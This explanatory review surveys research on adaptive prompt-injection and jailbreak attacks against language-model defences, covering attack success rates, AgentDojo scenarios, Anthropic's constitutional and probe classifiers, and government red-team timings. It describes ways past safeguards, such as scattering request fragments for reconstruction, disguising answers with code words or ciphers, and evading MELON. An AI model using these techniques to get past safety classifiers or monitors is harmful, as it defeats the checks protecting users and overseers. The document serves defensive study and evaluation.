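*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argued that the field had forgotten its earlier lessons when it turned to language models. Developers were again testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or running generic attack programs with small budgets. The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tried to break 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero.

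The defences fell into four families. Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the text the model reads. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Detectors are separate classifiers that look for malicious text. The last family relies on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden test of whether the incoming text has hijacked the model.

The paper considers three levels of access. An attacker might have the model's weights, its answers and the probabilities behind them, or only the text of its answers. The paper also describes four kinds of attacker: programs that follow gradients, a language model trained to attack through reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising attempts, and people. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues ran only the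 attacks they expected to work best against each defence.

| Defence | Family | Location | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Outside | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Outside | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Outside | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Weights | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Weights | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Weights | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Outside | 90% |
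| PromptGuard | Detector | Outside | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Outside | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Outside | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Outside | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret | Outside | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of it |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and their figures are the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled. The other ten defend against prompt injection. For most of them, the figure is the share of 80 scenarios in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents, in which the search found a working injection within 800 queries. The AgentDojo figures for prompting defences and detectors are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

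The prompting defences did not measurably change which types of attack worked. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had looked very effective against static attacks in some tests, with as few as 1% of attacks succeeding.

AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. The search raised this to 96%. The training did slow the attacker down. The median number of queries before the first success was 37, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model, but a program can easily send 37 queries.

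PIGuard held up better than the other detectors, but the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep any of their apparent robustness if tuned to block fewer harmless inputs.

Attackers defeated MELON more often when they knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task. If the agent takes the same actions, MELON flags them as the result of instructions in the incoming text. On Llama 3.3, an attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one who had the full description succeeded in 95%.

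People did better than the programs. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the search and the competitors attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Comparing many people with a single run of a program favours the people, but the best individual who tried all 29 also beat the search, with 75%.

### Location and outcome

Attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against each of the three defences in the model's weights. PIGuard, the least broken of the twelve defences, was outside the model. The location of a defence therefore did not by itself determine whether it survived.

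Nasr and colleagues put more emphasis on how developers built the defences. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing, used a fixed set of training examples, as did StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Detectors have the same weakness because developers train them on known attacks too. In the work on images, training gave meaningful robustness only when it kept generating new attacks against the model as it changed, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. This suggests that the argument for defences in the weights depends heavily on the training method.

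The search results for different models complicate the picture, though. Each figure here is the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 99% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 95% | 84% |

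With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with either Spotlighting or MELON. OpenAI's training is the likeliest explanation, which would favour building defences into the weights, but the experiment wasn't designed to find the cause. Nasr and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini.

### How far the results reach

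The study mostly tested defences one at a time. The table above includes some pairs, such as PIGuard in front of MetaSecAlign, where the search still succeeded in 64% of scenarios. The study did not test attacks on anything like a full hosted service, with several classifiers, reviews of past conversations and the power to ban accounts.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computation it would take to break. Some of their attacks also used information that customers of a hosted service often can't see. The attack on Circuit Breakers used the probabilities the model gave to harmful text, and the search received the detectors' confidence scores.

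Results from the competition suggest that a defence can make attacks much harder even when some still succeed, which the headline figures don't show. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of competitors' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an attacker would need about 9 attempts on average without MELON and 250 with it. MELON failed if the standard is that no attack ever succeeds, but a developer who watches for repeated attacks would much rather face an attacker who needs 250 attempts. These results are noisy because they come from one pair of tasks and a changing group of competitors. For example, on another model the success rate was higher with PromptGuard than without it, although a detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

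We also can't use the success rates to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks, models and definitions of success. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing them. For example, the rates of 100% for Circuit Breakers and 90% for Model Armor don't show that a detector is the better choice.

The study left out some important defences. It tested Model Armor, a commercial Google product, but not Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's screening system for its own models. It also skipped designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the study's scenarios, an attack on such a design would be certain to fail because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. But many useful tasks require an agent to read something before deciding what to do.

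### Learning from one round to the next

An attacker can adapt to a defence without knowing its design in advance. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an agent handles material that an attacker partly controls. In one, the agent decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the rebuttal to its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could see its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model started afresh each time.

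In the first round, the attacker succeeded in none of the contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, its success rate was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and all three rates were still rising when the contests ended. The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, gives slightly different figures, from 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

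An attacker with 15 rounds also has 15 chances to win, so the increase might have had nothing to do with learning. To check, Jain and colleagues compared attackers who could see their earlier attempts with attackers who couldn't, giving both 15 tries in three scenarios. Those who could see their attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none. In these scenarios, at least, adaptation accounted for nearly all of the attackers' success.

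Memory can help the defender too. The same attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. An attacker could avoid this by opening a new session, unless the developer links sessions.

The benchmark also helps explain why static tests mislead. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The inputs worked in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 12% of trials against the other two models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) similarly found that attacks tuned on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, although an automated attack aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded in about 5% of attempts. Static tests usually consist of attacks that people found against older models, so a new model may score well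 mainly because the attacks weren't designed for it.

The benchmark is a poor guide to which model is safest because most pairings had only five contests per scenario. The models' weaknesses varied a lot by task. In a larger follow-up, Gemini accepted the bad paper in 47 of 60 contests and Opus in none, but Opus gave away a protected password in 38 of 60 and Gemini in 12.

### Defences that have since faced adaptive attacks

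Since the Nasr study, a defence outside the model has held in at least one adaptive test, though the task was narrow. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets placed in a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each answer before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. A developer who knows the secrets can tell a program exactly what to look for, which isn't possible when the task is to recognise help with a weapon.

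Rules that limit an agent's actions are similarly exact and may prove just as durable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, against strong attackers who know the rules, and notes that nobody yet knows whether these defences would withstand such attacks.

Defences that read a model's internal activations can still be bypassed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examines a jailbreak defence that checks those activations for signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak attempt. An attack designed against this detector succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against the full defence. The attack used the model's internals, which an ordinary customer of a hosted service can't access, so the result is weaker evidence about probes on hosted models than about this method on open-weight ones.

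Several of the stronger recent results come from defences trained into the model's weights, roughly in line with the image research. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that existing defences do worse against adaptive attacks. Across several defences on a small open-weight model, the most successful static attack on each worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. They then trained models to check whether each action follows from the user's request, using attacks from a model that earned extra reward for finding unfamiliar strategies.

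Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the two defended models. The average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75%, which would correspond to seven and nine successes in 240 trials. That is a big improvement, but the models were small, each attack covered only 40 cases, and the defence's developers also chose the attacks.

OpenAI applied a similar idea on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model and a group of defending models against each other, rewarding the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for finishing their tasks despite them. In scenarios from a public competition, the attacker, also called GPT-Red, found more working injections than human red-teamers had. This result weakens Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and reverses the advantage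 people had in the 2025 study.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the competition's scenarios, which OpenAI had left out of the training, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a hard set of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. On other attacks and tasks held back from training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". The main weakness of the evidence is that GPT-Red helped to train the model it was testing, and a different attacker might use tricks that GPT-Red never found.

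Experiments at Google DeepMind show how much the choice of attacker can matter. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents that shared notes and could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. The agents tried to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so that the target couldn't resist merely by recognising harm. The experiments ran with Google's external defences switched off.

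Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 queries when earlier Gemini models ran the attack, so an evaluator with only these weaker attackers could have reported perfect robustness. When Argon itself ran the attack, the target resisted in 87 scenarios over 150 queries and in 66 over the full budget.

Even so, 66% is a large advance. Under the same full attack, three earlier Gemini models resisted in 1%, 6% and 10% of scenarios, and three recent open-weight models resisted in 1% each. The external defences were off, so the improvement must come from the model itself. A model's own resistance can therefore grow substantially from one version to the next.

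The 66% may still overstate Argon's resistance, because the agents attacking Argon in that test worked from a fixed store of strategies. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios over 150 queries when the agents started with no stored strategies and could not save new ones. It resisted in 5% when they could carry successful strategies from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues did not report this experiment for Argon.

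They conclude that developers should combine hardened models with other defences, but their experiments give little evidence of how much those defences would add. In their only test with Google's external defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. That is far fewer than in the main experiment, but the scenarios, attacker and number of queries also differed.

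## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Nasr and colleagues broke four text detectors but did not test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic published the first version of this screening system in January 2025 and, a year later, a successor that needs much less compute. It designed both to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid outsiders to attack them. It also described the weaknesses the testers found, so the two versions show how a defence outside the model can change after people get past it.

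### Written rules and synthetic examples

The system starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the rules for chemical weapons, which allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications but block help with purifying restricted chemicals or making them on a larger scale. The list of allowed topics is essential for limiting false refusals.

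A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic used a model that had not been trained to refuse, so that it would write harmful material as well as harmless. The model wrote requests and answers for each category in the constitution. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and added harmless requests collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

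The first version had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier labeled the prompt. The output classifier read only the answer, so Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for the model to answer in.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still streaming. After each token, meaning a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Let $z_t$ be the classifier's raw score after $t$ tokens, and let $\sigma$ be the function that converts a score into a probability. Training on $\sigma(z_t)$ at every token is stable, but it doesn't match how the system behaves in use, where one high score is enough to end the answer for good. The highest probability so far is a better match, but training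 on it from the start can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues move gradually from one to the other:

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\,\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s),$$

where $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered each of them up to $15,000 for finding a single method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. A language model compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and graded it by how much of the same information it contained.

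None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine answered more than six questions at that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model's answers, no report answered more than five.

The prototype was far too strict to use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The best attacks mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that earned marks through their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer, which would have happened even with a perfect classifier.

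Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see which part of the system stopped the attacks. The attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts that got an answer meeting the half-detail standard, was about 16% for a model with no refusal training. This rate was low probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The rate fell to 14% with ordinary refusal training, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

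They also sketch how much partial success would help someone with a long project. They assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with probability 0.6, based on the most successful participant. If the steps were independent and partial answers were useless, the chance of detailed help with all of 20 steps would be

$$0.6^{20}\approx 0.004\%.$$

The protection would be weaker than calculated, because an attacker could retry a failed step, and a method that works on one step may well work on the next. But the calculation shows why the developers worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, which remove the independence between steps altogether.

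The next version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed topics. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test in which 86% of synthetic jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded against the model with classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

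The 0.38 figure is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the false-refusal rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total over seven days. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The successful attacks included ciphers, role play and harmless code words for dangerous substances.

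The demo was easier to beat than a real service in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and then retrained the classifiers. So the demo showed that a few hundred motivated people could beat a fixed filter in less than a week.

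### Attacks that exploit the gap between two filters

In further testing, two classes of attack got past the separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls them reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters harmless-looking pieces of a harmful request through a longer text and has the model put them together, so the input classifier receives only the pieces. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, as with the "food flavourings" mentioned earlier. Some disguises, such as standard encodings, can be recognised from the answer alone, but others can be understood only with the prompt.

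Disguises can also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this type on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A successful jailbreak may therefore give an attacker a much weaker assistant than the one other customers use. This would hurt novices most, because they can't check the chemistry to tell which answers are wrong. But the gap between 32.3% and 49% suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less. Two jailbreaks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how useful they are, because the rate only counts how many questions get answered.

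### Reading the answer together with the prompt

To fix this, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. This helps with code words. It also makes reconstruction attacks easier to catch, because the model often puts the pieces together once it starts to reply.

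To compare systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got a model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the researchers' version of the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate per attempt. Four of the attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and the red-teamers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

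The developers gave the exchange classifier no special training. They let their standard input classifier read the answer as well, so access to the whole conversation may explain much of the gain. Model size may also explain some of it, because the old output classifier was smaller than its replacement. The new arrangement used 50% more computation, which may have contributed too. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

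This repair covered a whole class of attacks at once by removing the division between the filters that those attacks exploited. Critics of patching say this rarely happens.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious traffic

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so checking all of them with a large classifier is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues used a small classifier first and ran the large one only on exchanges that the small one flagged, a design they call a cascade. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the large classifier checks a flagged exchange before it is refused. OpenAI's two-level system is similar, but its first level looks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harmful use.

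If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first sends on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2.$$

Anthropic's first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. With $c_2=1$, this gives $C\approx0.33+0.10=0.43$. The cascade with updated models used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, more than half of that saving.

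Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No bounty participant found a method that got answers to all eight questions in the required detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty missed jailbreaks that more capable attackers could find, which is a reason to treat the programme's other counts with caution.

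### A probe in place of the first classifier

The first stage accounts for $0.33$ of the cascade's $0.43$ in compute, or about 77%, so making the second stage more efficient would save little. Anthropic instead replaced the first stage with a probe that reuses activations the protected model has already computed while writing its answer.

The probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. Let $\psi_t$ be the list of activations after token $t$, taken from every layer of the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

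$$p_t=\sigma\!\left(W^\top\psi_t+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training sets the list of multipliers $W$ and the constant $b$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of one of Google's open-weight models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model run as a classifier.

A single odd token can produce a high score, and in a streaming system one high score can be enough to stop an answer. The developers therefore average the raw scores over the last $M$ tokens during training:

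$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top\psi_{t-k}+b\right).$$

They found that $M=16$ worked best. With less smoothing, isolated spikes made the probe less accurate, and much more smoothing also made it worse. In use, they replace this smoothing with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

The training labels cause another problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge it token by token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, since half the examples containing it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight that depends on the score there:

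$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge M} w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s\ge M}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, equal to $-\ln p$ for a harmful exchange and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one. The constant $\tau$, which the developers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

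For example, suppose the probe's smoothed scores at three positions are $-4$, $-4$ and $3$ (invented numbers). The first two scores strongly indicate harmless text, and the third indicates harmful text.

| True label of the exchange | Average penalty without weights | Penalty with weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty for calling the opening harmless, but if it is harmless, the weights roughly triple the penalty for the false alarm. Both effects suit a system in which a single alarm can block the rest of an answer.

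Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best. The probe was set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. That was better than the cascade's small classifier and nearly as good as its large one, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test was also static, so attackers could not adapt to the probe.

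### Why the probe and the classifier miss different attacks

Cunningham and colleagues ranked the red-teaming exchanges by each classifier's score, then compared the rankings. The large text classifier's ranking matched the small text classifier's more closely than it matched the probe's, although all three were trained on the same kind of data.

The likely reason is that the probe and the text classifiers use different inputs. Both text classifiers are language models that have to interpret the words, so a disguise that fools one has a good chance of fooling the other. The probe uses the internal activations of the model that is answering. That model has to decode a disguised request to give useful help, and its activations may then contain signs of harm that are hard to find in the text. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate these activations than to trick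 the model into a bad answer. The experiment measured the difference between the rankings but didn't test these explanations.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the large text classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped much less, as one would expect if layers with shared weaknesses add little to each other. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same exchanges they used to report the results, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

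The final system runs the probe on everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. For that traffic, it combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

This cuts compute to about a fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### How much better the newest system is

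The table compares the four systems using counts, compute use and refusal rates from Cunningham and colleagues. Compute is shown relative to the first system, and the intervals are calculated from the counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 100 | 0.073% |
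| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last system as the most robust they tested. Its discovery rate is the lowest, but it rests on a single discovery. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval contains the expected numbers that are reasonably compatible with seeing exactly one. The lower end $\lambda_L$ and upper end $\lambda_U$ solve

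$$1-e^{-\lambda_L}=0.025,\qquad e^{-\lambda_U}(1+\lambda_U)=0.025,$$

which gives 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing by 198 thousand attempts gives a rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand. The oldest system's rate of 0.0187 is well inside that range.

If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, red-teamers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck, or about 15% allowing for uncertainty in the older rate, so the result isn't strong evidence of an improvement. Another 198,000 attempts with only one more discovery would have lowered the top of the interval to 0.018 per 1,000 attempts, just below the old rate.

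The evidence for reading prompt and answer together is somewhat stronger. The three newer systems, which all do this, had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would happen about 4.5% of the time.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the campaigns are alike, and neither is quite true. One skilled person can make several discoveries. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the raw rates may understate the improvement.

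Discovery times don't settle the question either. The newest system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues note is the longest minimum time of the four systems. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The two-stage cascade's vulnerabilities took 33 hours to find on average.

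The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system depends on the definition. No attack got answers to all eight questions, but the one high-risk vulnerability must have produced answers to six or seven. Cunningham and colleagues themselves define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions in a domain, and the red-teamers did find one by that standard.

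The new classifiers clearly use less computing power, but the fall in refusals is smaller than it looks. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of running the new classifiers in the background on real traffic. Some of the requests they flagged may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be slightly lower.

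### How long experts take to break deployed systems

Anthropic ran all of these tests itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several companies, and its red team measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The red team needed 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse and over seven hours to do the same with the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

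These times come from one measurement on each of two systems, and they cover different kinds of work. The experts looked up and applied an attack that was already public for the first system, but had to develop a new one for the second. The 10 minutes excludes the time it took to invent the public attack, so the second system may not be 40 times harder to break from scratch. Still, an attacker with access to the same public material would have faced the same increase in difficulty. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

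In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By then, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the attacks avoided the large loss of capability that some disguises cause.

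Protection was also much weaker outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's red-teaming, Xander Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Protection also varied by company, with some recent models taking around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours. Open-weight models had the weakest protection.

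Newer tests show the same unevenness. In July 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried 1,500 combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques on leading models for *AI Security Leaderboard*. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, including biology and hacking. None was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while 448 were against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5 had improved on the previous version in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks among experts' combinations fell from ten to zero, but it was no better overall in the other areas.

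*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak below $300 for Grok and Gemini and at least an estimated $14,000 for the other two. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the better results show resistance to common techniques but not to a determined expert.

Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker reports a simpler measure, the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. In late 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon.

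### Classifiers or training

The Institute attributes the improvement to three causes: new safety training, such as a method OpenAI uses to teach models to reason about their rules; real-time monitoring, such as Anthropic's classifiers; and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Davies also mentions separate classifiers and additional training as two forms a company's investment might take, but neither source compares the two.

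Models have not become much harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. In data from a public red-teaming competition, a model's score on GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Greater capability can even help the attacker, if the model understands a language or code that a weaker classifier can't read. This suggests that understanding requests better won't be enough to make a model refuse the harmful ones.

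Protection is stronger in some subjects than in others, which is some evidence that classifiers are responsible. Refusal training usually covers all kinds of harm, while Anthropic built its classifiers for a few dangerous subjects, and protection is strongest in one of them, biology. But a company can also concentrate its refusal training on biology, and biological weapons may be easier to defend against because fewer innocent requests resemble the harmful ones.

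Sharma and colleagues' experiments separate the effects of refusal training and classifiers more directly. With the model held fixed, refusal training reduced the success rate of attacks only from 16% to 14% in one test, and classifiers then reduced it to 0.5%. In the other test, classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%. These differences are large, but the experiments compare new, purpose-built classifiers with the general refusal training of a 2024 model. They don't show how well a model would resist attack if its developers put the same effort into training it to do so. Cunningham and colleagues suggest some training of this kind as well, to make the protected model refuse requests to disguise its answers.

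## Training a model to resist harmful requests

In Anthropic's tests, general refusal training blocked very few of the attacks that the company's classifiers later caught. Research from 2024 helps explain why, having found that refusal training changes little inside a model. Developers have since tried several ways to make deeper changes.

### Refusal in the first few words

Refusals tend to start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to a small chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made a version of the model without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model that has only learned to predict text will usually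 keep apologizing if its answer starts with an apology, so safety training can succeed by making that opening likely and leaving everything after it almost unchanged.

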